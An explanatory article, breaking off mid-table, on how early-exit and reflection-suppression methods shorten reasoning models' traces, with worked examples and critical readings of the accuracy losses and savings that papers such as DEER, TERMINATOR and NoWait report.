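# What early exit and reflection pruning show about verification in reasoning models

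## What is a verification passage, and when would it be idle?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working-out, called a trace, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed in early 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first highly capable reasoning model whose trace anyone could read. The length of a trace is usually counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words in which a model writes. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged about 5,800 tokens a problem on one set of school competition problems and about 23,000 on a harder set.

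Much of this text comes after the model has already written down an answer. The model multiplies the result back, solves the problem a second way, or rereads the question. This takes time and money, so researchers have built many methods to cut it. They tend to report that accuracy hardly falls. Whether this means the checks do nothing depends on which text a method cuts and on what "nothing" means.

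### The parts of a trace

In many open reasoning models, the trace, or working-out, sits between two special markers. The second, called the end-of-thinking marker, closes the trace, and the model then writes its reply to the user. The model normally generates this marker itself, as it does any other token.

Here is a short invented trace for the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6?"

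| Text | Part |
|---|---|
| Multiples of 4: there are 25. Multiples of 6: there are 17. | working |
| Wait, 6 × 17 = 102, which is over 100. So 16. | reflection, before any answer |
| Multiples of 12 are in both lists, and there are 8. So 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. | first answer |
| Let me double-check. Each run of twelve numbers has four hits: the 4th, 6th, 8th and 12th. Eight runs reach 96, which gives 32, and 100 is one more. 33. | verification passage |
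| But does "from 1 to 100" include 100? Yes. So 33. | verification passage |
| (end-of-thinking marker) | end of the trace |
| There are 33 such numbers. | final answer |

The first answer is the first point in a trace where the model states a candidate answer to the question, whether or not it is right. The 25 and the 16 do not count, because the question does not ask for them. Kang and colleagues used a language model to find these points, and told it to accept any line that gives the requested quantity or leaves only a trivial last step. Human reviewers checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%.

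A verification passage is text after the first answer that re-checks, re-derives or questions it. Kang and colleagues use "reflection" only for the text between one candidate answer and the next, but the word more commonly covers any passage in which the model comments on or revises its own reasoning, before or after the first answer. The correction of 17 to 16 is a reflection in this wider sense but not a verification passage, because the model had not yet given an answer.

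Real traces look much like the invented one, only longer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b looks for the inverse of 997 modulo 1000, the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 997 and divided by 1000. The model arrives at 333 and confirms it by calculating 997 × 333 = 332,001. It writes the final answer, adds "Done", and then derives 333 again with a different algorithm. Marjanović and colleagues give a more repetitive example, in which a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. DeepSeek-R1 gets the total of three almost at once, then repeatedly reconsiders what "half that much" could refer to and reaches three each time, a behaviour they call rumination.

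### What the methods cut

Early exit ends the trace before the model would end it. In Nguyen and colleagues' formal description, the method keeps the first t tokens, unchanged, of a trace that would have run to T tokens. It then appends something that closes the working-out (usually the end-of-thinking marker) and has the model write its answer from the question and the shortened trace. An exit rule, a test applied during the trace, decides where to cut. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes how DEER, for instance, has the model produce a trial answer partway through and stops if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. In the invented trace, a well-placed exit would remove the two verification passages, but a badly placed one might stop at "there are 17". Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some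 models go on reasoning after the inserted marker, inside what should be the reply, and later write a second marker of their own.

Reflection suppression blocks the words that open a reflection or makes them less likely. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, lists "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm" among the usual targets, along with ordinary words like "but" and "again". The suppression applies to the whole trace, so in the example it would make both the question about whether 100 counts and the "Wait" that led from 17 to 16 less likely. From the first blocked word onwards, the model writes a different trace, which is why Nguyen and colleagues leave these methods out of their comparison of early exits.

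Length training changes the model, usually by rewarding right answers more when the trace is short. One such method, L1, puts an instruction like "Think for 500 tokens" in front of each training question. The trained model writes a new, shorter trace rather than cutting a particular passage from an existing one. The new trace may omit the checks, shorten the working before the first answer, or reach the answer by another route.

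A two-point loss in accuracy after an early exit placed exactly at the first answer comes from removing the text that followed. After suppression or length training, the first answers may also have become better or worse, and we can't separate the two effects without checking where the first answers occurred.

### Three senses of "idle"

When someone calls a verification passage idle, they may mean any of the following.

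- **Idle in the instance:** the passage left this answer unchanged.
- **Idle on average:** removing such passages leaves average accuracy unchanged over a set of problems.
- **Idle in principle:** the passage could not have changed the answer.

The check by runs of twelve in the invented trace was idle in this instance, because the answer was 33 both before and after it. It was not idle in principle, because it could have led the model to correct a wrong answer. Suppose the model had never noticed its slip with the multiples of 6 and had first answered 25 + 17 − 8 = 34. The check doesn't use the 17, so it would still have given 33. The trace would then have contained two different totals, and the model might have gone back and found the mistake, although it might still have kept 34, since models sometimes pass over a contradiction.

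If the model had only added its three numbers again, it would have got 34 again and confirmed the error. Repeating the addition can catch a slip in the arithmetic but not a miscounted list. Likewise, asking whether "from 1 to 100" includes 100 can only catch a misreading. Whether a passage could have changed the answer therefore depends on the range of possible mistakes being considered, and a claim that a passage is idle in principle should specify that range.

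A verification passage that could not have changed the answer did not change it. If every verification passage were like that, removing them all would leave the average unchanged, provided that the removal itself did no damage. Neither implication holds in reverse. A reader can establish idleness in the instance from a single trace, and idleness on average from two runs over the same benchmark. Establishing idleness in principle takes fresh samples on the same problem, traces with a planted error, or measurements inside the model, because it concerns traces that the model did not write.

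*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace depend on one another, gives some reason to expect that checks are effective. It found that models do correct errors when they check individual steps. But most of those checks happen before the model reaches an answer, and a model that catches its arithmetic errors along the way may still be poor at overturning a conclusion it has already stated.

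### Rescue and spoiling

Later reasoning can turn a wrong first answer into a right final answer, which is a rescue, or a right first answer into a wrong final answer, which is a spoiling. Spoiling is a real risk. In another DeepSeek-R1 trace from Marjanović and colleagues, about seating eight people round a table, the model reaches the correct answer of 720 in its first pass, but many "Wait"s later it is considering 240 and 480.

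Take any set of problems. The ones that are right at the end are those that were right at the first answer, minus the spoiled ones, plus the rescued ones. Dividing by the number of problems gives an identity:

> final accuracy − first-answer accuracy = rescue rate − spoiling rate

Both rates are shares of all problems. The identity holds by arithmetic whatever the model does in between. An answer that goes from right to wrong and back counts as neither a rescue nor a spoiling.

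Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and 800 of its first answers are right. Later reasoning corrects 30 of the 200 wrong answers and changes 10 of the 800 right ones to wrong, so 820 are right at the end. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, a gain in the range that Kang and colleagues observed between first and final answers. Although the gain is only two percentage points, later reasoning corrects 15% of the wrong first answers.

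The same net change in accuracy can come from very different rates of rescue and spoiling. Suppose 800 first answers are right and 200 are wrong. A net gain of 20 problems could come from 20 rescues and no spoilings, or from 200 rescues and 180 spoilings, in which case the model would repair every error but spoil more than a fifth of its right answers. With 30 rescues and 30 spoilings, the passages would be idle on average but still change the outcome of 60 problems.

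In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) count repaired and broken answers separately, and their results show that the worry is practical. They had a Gemini model answer mathematics problems, told it that there might be an error, and had it answer again, which is a cruder set-up than checking within a single trace. Two fine-tuned versions had almost the same net gain between attempts. One gained 0.4 points by repairing its answers to 2.6% of all problems and breaking its answers to 2.2%, while the other gained nothing because it repaired none and broke none.

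The gain also depends on how many first answers are right. In the worked example, the model corrected 15% of its wrong answers and changed 1.25% of its right answers to wrong ones. At the same rates on easier problems, where 98% of first answers are right, checking corrects the answers to 0.3% of all problems and spoils about 1.2%, so accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points. The model is just as able to find errors, but accuracy falls because there are fewer errors to find.

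### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks, public problem sets with known answers, come up repeatedly in this literature.

- **MATH-500** is a fixed subset of 500 test problems from the MATH collection. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced the parent set, 12,500 problems from high-school competitions with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.
- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder competition whose two papers supply 30 problems a year with numerical answers. Studies name the year, as in AIME 2024.
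- **GPQA-Diamond** has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.
- **LiveCodeBench**, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, takes programming problems from contest websites and runs the model's program against hidden tests. Each problem carries its release date, so that testers can avoid those a model may have seen in training.
- **TruthfulQA**, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asks 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out common misconceptions such as the seven years of bad luck from a broken mirror.

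The benchmarks differ greatly in size, and also in difficulty. One problem is worth 0.2 points on MATH-500 and 3.3 points on one year's AIME, so a single changed answer on AIME moves the score by more than the whole gain in the example above. In 2025, Kang and colleagues put the accuracy of the best models above 95% on MATH-500 and gave a range of 30% to 80% for models on recent AIME exams. Small losses from cutting verification are therefore least surprising on MATH-500, where there are few wrong first answers to correct.

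The first answer is also easier to locate on some of these sets than on others. In mathematics it is a number, and in a multiple-choice question it is a letter. On LiveCodeBench it is a program, which Nguyen and colleagues found to average around 600 tokens. The program often opens with imports and a function header that would look much the same whether the solution is right or wrong. A model may also settle on an algorithm long before it writes any code, and it is unclear whether checking that algorithm counts as verification or as part of reaching a first answer.

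## How do early-exit methods stop a model, and what losses do they report?

The simplest early exit is a fixed budget, where the model reasons for up to, say, 8,000 tokens before the software running it makes it answer. This cuts reasoning short on hard problems but leaves plenty of room to recheck easy ones. The methods below instead decide when to stop each trace individually, and most of them use the same loop.

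1. The model writes its trace as usual until it reaches a checkpoint, which may be a set number of tokens, the end of a sentence, or a word such as "Wait".
2. The software reads a signal. Often it makes the model write a trial answer on the spot. Some methods read the model's hidden states instead, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each token.
3. An exit rule compares the signal with a threshold. If the signal falls short, the software throws away anything the model wrote for the check, and the model carries on from the checkpoint.
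4. If the signal passes, the software appends the end-of-thinking marker, and the model answers.

Trial answers use tokens even though they don't appear in the trace. A method that halves the trace may save much less than half the computation if it prompts the model for a trial answer every few sentences, so a reported saving means little unless we know whether it includes those tokens.

### Agreement between trial answers

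*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes Dynasor-CoT as a method that prompts the model for an answer at fixed token intervals and stops its reasoning once three answers in a row agree. The rule is based on the idea that if the model gives the same answer at every interruption, further reasoning seems unlikely to change it.

Yang and colleagues compared Dynasor-CoT with their own method, DEER, on three open models: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (a small model that DeepSeek trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1), Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. They used five benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K (school word problems), and 40 problems from the AMC, an easier competition than AIME. On average, Dynasor-CoT shortened the traces by only 7% to 16%, and accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +4.0 points. They attribute the small savings to the requirement that three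 answers agree. The model must reason for two more intervals after the answer first appears before it can exit, so some of the later reasoning always remains.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, checked the model's answer more often. After every sentence of a trace, they appended the end-of-thinking marker and recorded the answer. In one of their problems, Marilyn's record sold ten times as many copies as Harald's, and together they sold 88,000. Early in the trace the model answers 1,000, then 8,800. From the point where it divides 88,000 by 11, it answers 8,000 every time, although the trace goes on to check the result by multiplying back.

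Liu and Wang define the answer convergence ratio as the share of the trace before this last change. If the answer settles at the seventh of ten sentences, the ratio is 0.7. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the most common values were near 0 on NaturalQuestions (a set of factual questions), around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. They also report that answers to mathematics problems typically settle 60% of the way through the trace. A method that stopped as soon as the answer settled would therefore save roughly a fifth to two fifths of a typical MATH-500 trace, and less on the harder sets.

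No method can always stop a model at the point after which its answer will never change, because nobody can know where that point is until the trace is over. A hindsight exit point is a stopping point chosen with knowledge of the whole trace or of the true answer. Several methods use one as a target or as evidence of wasted reasoning, but the rules they apply during generation have to guess where it is.

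Liu and Wang's agreement rule, which stops a model when a fixed number of consecutive sentences yield the same answer, performs badly on hard problems. Across five open models, it raised accuracy on NaturalQuestions by 0.8 to 4.0 points with 21% to 45% fewer tokens, but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 23 to 39 points. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B dropped from 73.3% to 13.3%. A model that has barely started on a problem can repeat the same guess for several sentences, and the rule cannot distinguish that guess from a settled answer. In their abstract, Liu and Wang report "little or no accuracy drop" for their methods, which is true only of some of them on some benchmarks.

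Liu and Wang propose two further methods. The first raises the probability of the end-of-thinking marker while the model writes, and it lowered MATH-500 scores by 2 to 26 points. The second, Learn-to-Stop, does much better than the agreement rule. It feeds the hidden states at each sentence into a small neural network trained to recognise the hindsight exit point. On MATH-500 it lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and saved 10% to 32% of the tokens. Liu and Wang report no AIME result for Learn-to-Stop.

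### Confidence in a trial answer

DEER looks only where the model seems about to change course. In the main experiments the cue is the word "Wait". When the model produces it, the software swaps in a prompt for a final answer, and the model writes a trial answer inside a box. The exit rule then scores the answer by the model's own probabilities:

> C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and each p is the probability of the model's most likely token at that position. DEER exits if C is above 0.95. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, C is about 0.956, which just passes. Yang and colleagues found that results barely changed for thresholds between 0.90 and 0.97. Thresholds below 0.90 reduced accuracy for little extra saving, and thresholds above 0.97 made the traces longer.

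They print one trace in full. The problem gives three corners of a parallelogram, (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4). The task is to find x + y, where (x, y) is the fourth corner and x is greater than 7.

| Working before the checkpoint | Trial answer | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model joins the corners in the order given and gets (6, −1). | 6 + (−1) | 0.7344 | continue |
| It sees that x must be greater than 7, tries again with midpoints, and gets (6, −1) once more. | 10 | 0.5312 | continue |
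| It pairs the corners differently and gets (8, 9), which fits. | 17 | 0.9993 | exit |

The correct answer is 17. At the first checkpoint the model had not yet mentioned the conflict with x > 7, but its confidence was already well below the threshold. DEER discarded the trial answer and kept the "Wait", and the model then noticed the conflict. In the terms of the previous section, DEER kept the reflections that came before the first answer and removed whatever would have followed it.

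The last row also shows a weakness. The model had just worked out that x + y = 17, so a trial answer at that point was little more than a copy. If it had mistakenly written 16 in the last line, it would probably have answered 16 with much the same confidence. The score measures how strongly the text so far determines the answer, whether or not that answer is right. DEER is therefore likely to cut a verification passage that corrects a stated mistake.

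Yang and colleagues motivated DEER with a pilot on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They had the model write complete traces, split them at words like "Wait", and kept the problems whose traces had more than five pieces. They then cut each trace at points from 20% to 90% of its pieces and had the model answer. With the cut at 20%, the model still correctly answered 60.8% of the MATH-500 problems it had gotten right with the full trace, and 35.1% of those on GPQA-Diamond. They present these figures as evidence of overthinking, but the same exit lost 39% of the right answers on MATH-500 and 65% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would keep a quarter.

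On AIME 2024, they report that about 75% of problems had some exit point that gave a correct answer, and that 36.7% had one in the first half of the trace. These are also hindsight exit points, because finding them requires the true answer. Each trace was cut at several points, so some of the correct answers will be luck.

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reports that its method shortened traces by 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 points across 11 models and 10 benchmarks. The largest cut in length and the largest gain in accuracy came from the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but on different benchmarks. Its traces shrank by 80.1% on three programming benchmarks, where accuracy rose by 0.3 points, and by 38.5% on the five mathematics and science benchmarks, where accuracy rose by 5.0 points. The smallest cut, 19.1%, came from QwQ-32B,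 whose accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

These figures are all averages over several benchmarks, and some of the individual results are losses. Qwen3-14B gained 6.7 points on AIME 2024 but lost 2.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where DEER cut its traces by about 60%. Full-size DeepSeek-R1 made one extra error on each of the two sets it was tested on.

DEER can raise accuracy even though it only removes reasoning, probably partly because it stops the model before further reasoning loses a right answer. Yang and colleagues find that DEER turned more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. They also show a trace in which the model had the right answer at once, got a different one by another route, and then checked back and forth without ever giving a final answer.

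The DEER experiments capped each output at 16,384 tokens, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 13,765 tokens on AIME 2024 without early exit. Many traces very likely hit the cap, and a model that hits the cap before answering scores nothing. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model scored 23.7%, below chance, and DEER raised it to 31.3%. When Yang and colleagues varied the cap, DEER improved accuracy more at tighter caps. Part of the improvement therefore comes from getting the model to answer before it reaches the cap.

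### Signals inside the model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, read the model's hidden states directly with a probe, a small, separately trained classifier, rather than relying on a trial answer. They split traces at phrases such as "double-check" and "another way", and used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find the intermediate answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong. The probe takes the hidden state at the last token of a piece and estimates the probability that the answer there is right. A linear probe was often enough.

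The probes worked well on problems like those they were trained on. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the estimated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.03 on average. Hidden states from partway through a piece, before the model had written the answer, also carried some information about whether the answer would be correct. A probe trained on a Llama model of the same size that had no reasoning training did much worse.

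Zhang and colleagues then used the probe as an exit rule. In each finished trace, they accepted the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy was 88.6%, the same as without early exit, and the traces were 19% shorter. At 0.85, the traces were 24% shorter and accuracy was 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token count. The test covers a single 8B model on MATH. It also takes answers already written in finished traces, so it doesn't measure how well the model answers from a truncated trace.

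*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) decides at every token whether to end the reasoning. It uses a one-layer network, copied from the reasoning model's last layer and trained to recognise whether the model's final answer has already appeared. Reasoning ends when most of the network's ten latest predictions are positive. The method needs no trial answers and no threshold tuned for each benchmark.

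The training labels took more work than the classifier. For each trace, a larger language model extracted the final answer, located the passage that first derived it, and checked that the passage contained it. A plain text search would be unreliable because a number like 42 can appear by coincidence long before the model derives its answer. The pipeline kept about 75% of roughly 110,000 traces from Qwen3-8B. The dropped traces had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for the kept ones, and Nagle and colleagues attribute the extra length to restatements, abandoned attempts and repeated verification. The training data therefore underrepresented the traces with the most checking, though the test benchmarks were unfiltered.

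TERMINATOR shortened the traces of two Qwen3 and two Ministral 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by 14% to 55% on average across MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and the programming benchmark HumanEval. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, no competing method had both higher accuracy and shorter traces. One competitor, Dynasor, was set to wait for eight agreeing answers, and it shortened traces a lot but lost a lot of accuracy. Yang and colleagues had seen the opposite when it waited for three, so a comparison between methods depends heavily on how the testers configure the competing ones.

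Nagle and colleagues also plot accuracy against the point at which they cut the trace. Accuracy stays flat once the final answer has appeared, and they conclude that further reasoning does not improve performance. This is close to true by definition. Suppose a model first answers 34 and a later check changes it to 33. TERMINATOR's target is the first appearance of 33, which comes after the check, so cutting there keeps every such correction, and the full trace ends with the same answer anyway. The flat curve is good evidence that the labels are in the right place, but it can't show that checks after a model's *first* answer are useless, even on average.

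### The model's own judgement

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces DTSR, a method that asks the model whether it has reasoned enough. DTSR runs a check when the model writes a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "But let me", provided that at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check. It puts the question and the trace so far into a separate prompt and asks the model to score, from 0 to 100, whether the reasoning is sufficient to answer. The trace ends only if the score is 100. On one mathematics problem, Qwen3-14B scored its own reasoning 75 at the first check and 100 at the fourth.

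When Xiang and colleagues asked the model the question in the middle of its trace instead of in a separate prompt, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.0% to 94.2%, and the traces were almost 50% longer. The model seems to judge reasoning better when it reads it as someone else's.

They chose a score over DEER's probabilities because reasoning models are often confident in wrong answers. They report that, for this reason, DEER's original set-up also requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking marker itself after the trial answer. A version that used the confidence score alone did worst on MATH-500.

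DTSR's reported losses are small. On average across GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, GPQA-Diamond and the harder OlympiadBench, Qwen3-8B lost 0.9 points, Qwen3-14B gained 0.4 and Qwen3-32B lost 0.1, with traces 28.9% to 34.9% shorter. On LiveCodeBench, the two smaller models wrote less than half as much as without DTSR and scored slightly lower. Stopping on a score also works when there is no short answer to extract, as with an essay question.

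PUMA, from 2026, uses yet another signal, the redundancy of successive steps in the trace.

### Savings, losses and the price of looking

| Method | Models and benchmarks | Traces shorter by | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynasor-CoT, as Yang and colleagues ran it | 3 models, 5 benchmarks | 7% to 16% | −0.5 to +4.0 | no separate figure |
| Agreement rule, Liu and Wang | 5 models, MATH-500 | 58% to 77% | −39 to −23 | no separate figure |
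| Learn-to-Stop, Liu and Wang | 5 models, MATH-500 | 10% to 32% | −5 to −1 | reads hidden states |
| DEER, Yang and colleagues | 11 models, 10 benchmarks | 19.1% to 80.1% | +0.3 to +5.0 | apparently left out |
| Probe, Zhang and colleagues | 1 model, MATH | 19% or 24% | 0 or −0.4 | none written |
| TERMINATOR, Nagle and colleagues | 4 models, 4 benchmarks | 14% to 55% | best trade-off in 14 of 16 cases | none written |
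| DTSR, Xiang and colleagues | 3 models, 5 benchmarks | 28.9% to 34.9% | −0.9 to +0.4 | apparently left out |

The last column's entries for DEER and DTSR are inferred from their pseudocode. Both procedures return the trace without the trial answers or scores, so a count of the returned tokens would miss them. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a trial answer is a few tokens long, but in programming a trial answer is a whole program. On LiveCodeBench, DEER cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's output to 2,582 tokens a problem. If each trial program took, say, 600 tokens, five of them would add 3,000, more than the output itself.

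Yang and colleagues acknowledge that long trial answers reduce the savings on code, and they built a variant that writes the trial answer in parallel while the trace continues. Time per problem includes the time spent checking, even if the token count omits it. On MATH-500 and AMC, plain DEER cut this time by 27.9% to 40.1%, and the parallel variant cut it by 36.3% to 58.6%.

Xiang and colleagues measured less favourable times. In their tests, plain DEER took longer than no early exit, 4.2 seconds against 3.1 on MATH-500, apparently because their version made all the problems in a batch wait for one another before each check. DTSR took 1.9 seconds. Its checks generate almost no text, though the model has to process the whole trace again for each one.

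TERMINATOR runs its classifier at every token, which slowed generation by 10.8% for Qwen3-8B and 7.5% for Qwen3-14B. Because the traces were shorter, the time per problem still fell by more than half.

### The inference about redundant checks

Most of these papers go beyond the claim that early exit saves money. Xiang and colleagues write that further verification is redundant once a model has reached the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues describe "unnecessary re-checks" and conclude that models fail to use what their hidden states already encode. Liu and Wang say that the steps after convergence contribute little to the final prediction.

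Xiang and colleagues' version is true but not very useful. A check can't improve an answer that is already correct, but its purpose is to find out whether the answer is correct. Whether a check is worth its tokens therefore depends on all the answers that the model can't distinguish from the correct one before checking, including the wrong ones.

An exit rule also chooses which traces to stop. In one experiment on MATH-500, DEER stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-14B early on 87.6% of problems, and 93.4% of those answers were right. Overall accuracy was 89.6%, which means the model was right on only about 63% of the problems that DEER let run. Accuracy was one point higher than without early exit, so on the stopped problems the skipped checks would have made no difference on average, or done slight harm. The experiment does not measure the effect of checks on the remaining eighth of the problems, where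 the model was least sure and most often wrong, because DEER left those checks in.

Zhang and colleagues have the best argument for the stronger claim. If the hidden states already separate right answers from wrong ones, another check on an answer the probe scores as almost certainly right is unlikely to reveal much. It is unclear how far this extends. The probe trained on MATH was off by 0.28 on average when applied to AIME, compared with 0.10 for one trained on AIME. For harder problems, the probe would need retraining before anyone could rely on it to skip a check.

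## What happens when a model is kept from reflecting or from thinking at length?

Reflection suppression works on the choice of each next token. To make that choice, a model computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software can alter these scores before the model draws a token. If it sets the score of "Wait" to a very large negative number, the probability of "Wait" falls almost to zero, and the other tokens divide its share in proportion to their own. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score has a milder effect. Suppose that a model has just written "So 33." and is choosing among three continuations:

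| Next token | No intervention | Score of "Wait" lowered by 3 | "Wait" banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| "Therefore" | 30% | 57% | 60% |
| "Let" | 20% | 38% | 40% |

The ban doubles the probability of "Let", which may well be the start of "Let me double-check", so whether the model skips the check depends on what it writes instead.

### Blocking words everywhere

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents NoWait, a method that bans a list of words for the whole trace. To find the words, Wang and colleagues ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and picked out frequent ones. The printed list has 17 entries. "Wait", "hmm" and "double-check" plainly signal reflection, but the list also includes "but", "now", "other" and "any". NoWait blocks every token that contains a listed word, except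 for accidental matches that the researchers removed by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh".

The tests covered three models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. On AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, traces became 13% to 31% shorter. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and fell by up to 2.2 points in the other four. AIME 2025 is a slightly favourable test because the word list came from traces on the same problems.

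According to its abstract, NoWait works "without compromising model utility", but the paper also reports drops in accuracy. Both models tested on questions about images lost accuracy on all four benchmarks. The largest drop was on EMMA-mini, where Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote 60% less and its accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.50%. The Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 losses to distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the traces of another. The distilled models are also smaller than the Qwen3-32B they are compared with, so size could explain some of the difference.

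Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, studied R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model. Its wrong responses contained twice as many words like "wait" and "however" as its right ones, which they take as a sign that such words can do harm. But the correlation would appear even if the words were harmless, because a model tends to write more on hard problems and gets more of them wrong. In a more telling experiment, they inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none. The probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. A model that has started to reflect is apparently much more likely to do so again, which would help explain why some traces end in loops.

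Ding and colleagues suppressed these words with the thinking-token penalty, which normally lowers the scores of chosen words. They set it high enough to ban eight words and phrases. Responses became about 31% shorter, and the reported average accuracy went from 43.9% to 44.0%. However, the plain means of the six benchmark scores are 41.5% and 40.9%, a loss of 0.6 points. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points on four benchmarks and rose by 0.8 and 1.8 points on the other two.

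Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the milder version of the penalty on the same model, applying it only to "wait". The penalty saved no tokens at the recommended strength with a window of 600 tokens. With an unlimited window, it shortened responses by 22% and lowered average accuracy by one point.

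### Choosing when to block

The other methods try to suppress only the reflections that the model doesn't need. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, have the model write a trial answer at each blank line, much as DEER does. They measure the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The certainty C and the chance p of blocking a reflection word are

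> C = 1 − (average entropy of the trial answer) / ln V
>
> p = max(0, (C − 0.9) / 0.1)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The model keeps reasoning after the check, and a high C only makes it harder to write "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" or "Hmm".

A model can exceed the threshold of 0.9 even when it is undecided between two answers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, ln V is about 11.9. If the model gives equal probability to two one-token answers, its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, so its certainty C is 0.94 and the software blocks reflection words 42% of the time. In the example that Huang and colleagues print, the certainty is 0.926, so the chance of blocking is only 26%.

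Even so, the timing clearly matters. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AMC 2023 with fixed blocking chances and compared the results with their rule:

| Chance of blocking a reflection word | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 25% | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 50% | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| 100% | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Set by certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

The certainty rule shortens traces about as much as blocking reflections at random, but accuracy is 7 to 8 points higher. The size of this gap is uncertain because it amounts to eight to ten answers out of 120 (40 problems, three runs each). It still suggests that some reflections contribute to right answers, and that the model's confidence partly indicates which ones do.

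Liu and colleagues target what they call self-affirmation reflections, which merely confirm what the model has already written. They used another language model, which agreed with hand labels about 81% of the time, to sort the reflections in 500 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model had usually given the opening word of these reflections a lower probability than that of other reflections, as if it could as easily have continued the solution. They therefore block "Wait" only when its probability is below a threshold.

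According to Liu and colleagues, thresholds of 0.3 or less suppress self-affirmation while largely sparing other reflections. At 0.3, traces from five models became only 0.6% to 6.5% shorter. The main reported savings of 8.4% to 18.7% come from thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, at which the rule blocks nearly every "Wait" except those the model is almost certain to write. Most of the reported saving therefore can't be attributed to distinguishing self-affirmation from other reflections.

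*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experience-driven suppression, which is meant to prevent unneeded re-checks without banning any words. A small classifier detects sentences in which the model starts to re-check an earlier result. The software then searches a store of 10,000 past checks for the 30 in the most similar mathematical contexts. GPT-5 had labelled each stored check by whether it corrected an error or only confirmed a result. If more than 80% of the 30 only confirmed a result, the software inserts a sentence into the trace saying that the current result needs no further checking, and the model continues from there.

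Long and colleagues had earlier found that about 85% to 95% of such checks were confirmations. They conclude that checking is overused, but a correction rate of 5% to 15% per check isn't small when a trace contains many checks. With 20 checks and a correction rate of 10%, the model would correct two slips per problem, either of which might have spoiled the answer. In their own experiment, inserting the sentence after every detected check lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points and shortened traces by 11% to 13%. The selective version saved less but also lost less accuracy. The abstract's "up to 20.3%" saving comes from suppressing every check, while the selective method saved at most 16.8%.

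| Method | Tested on | Traces shorter by | Change in average accuracy (points) | Largest losses on single benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
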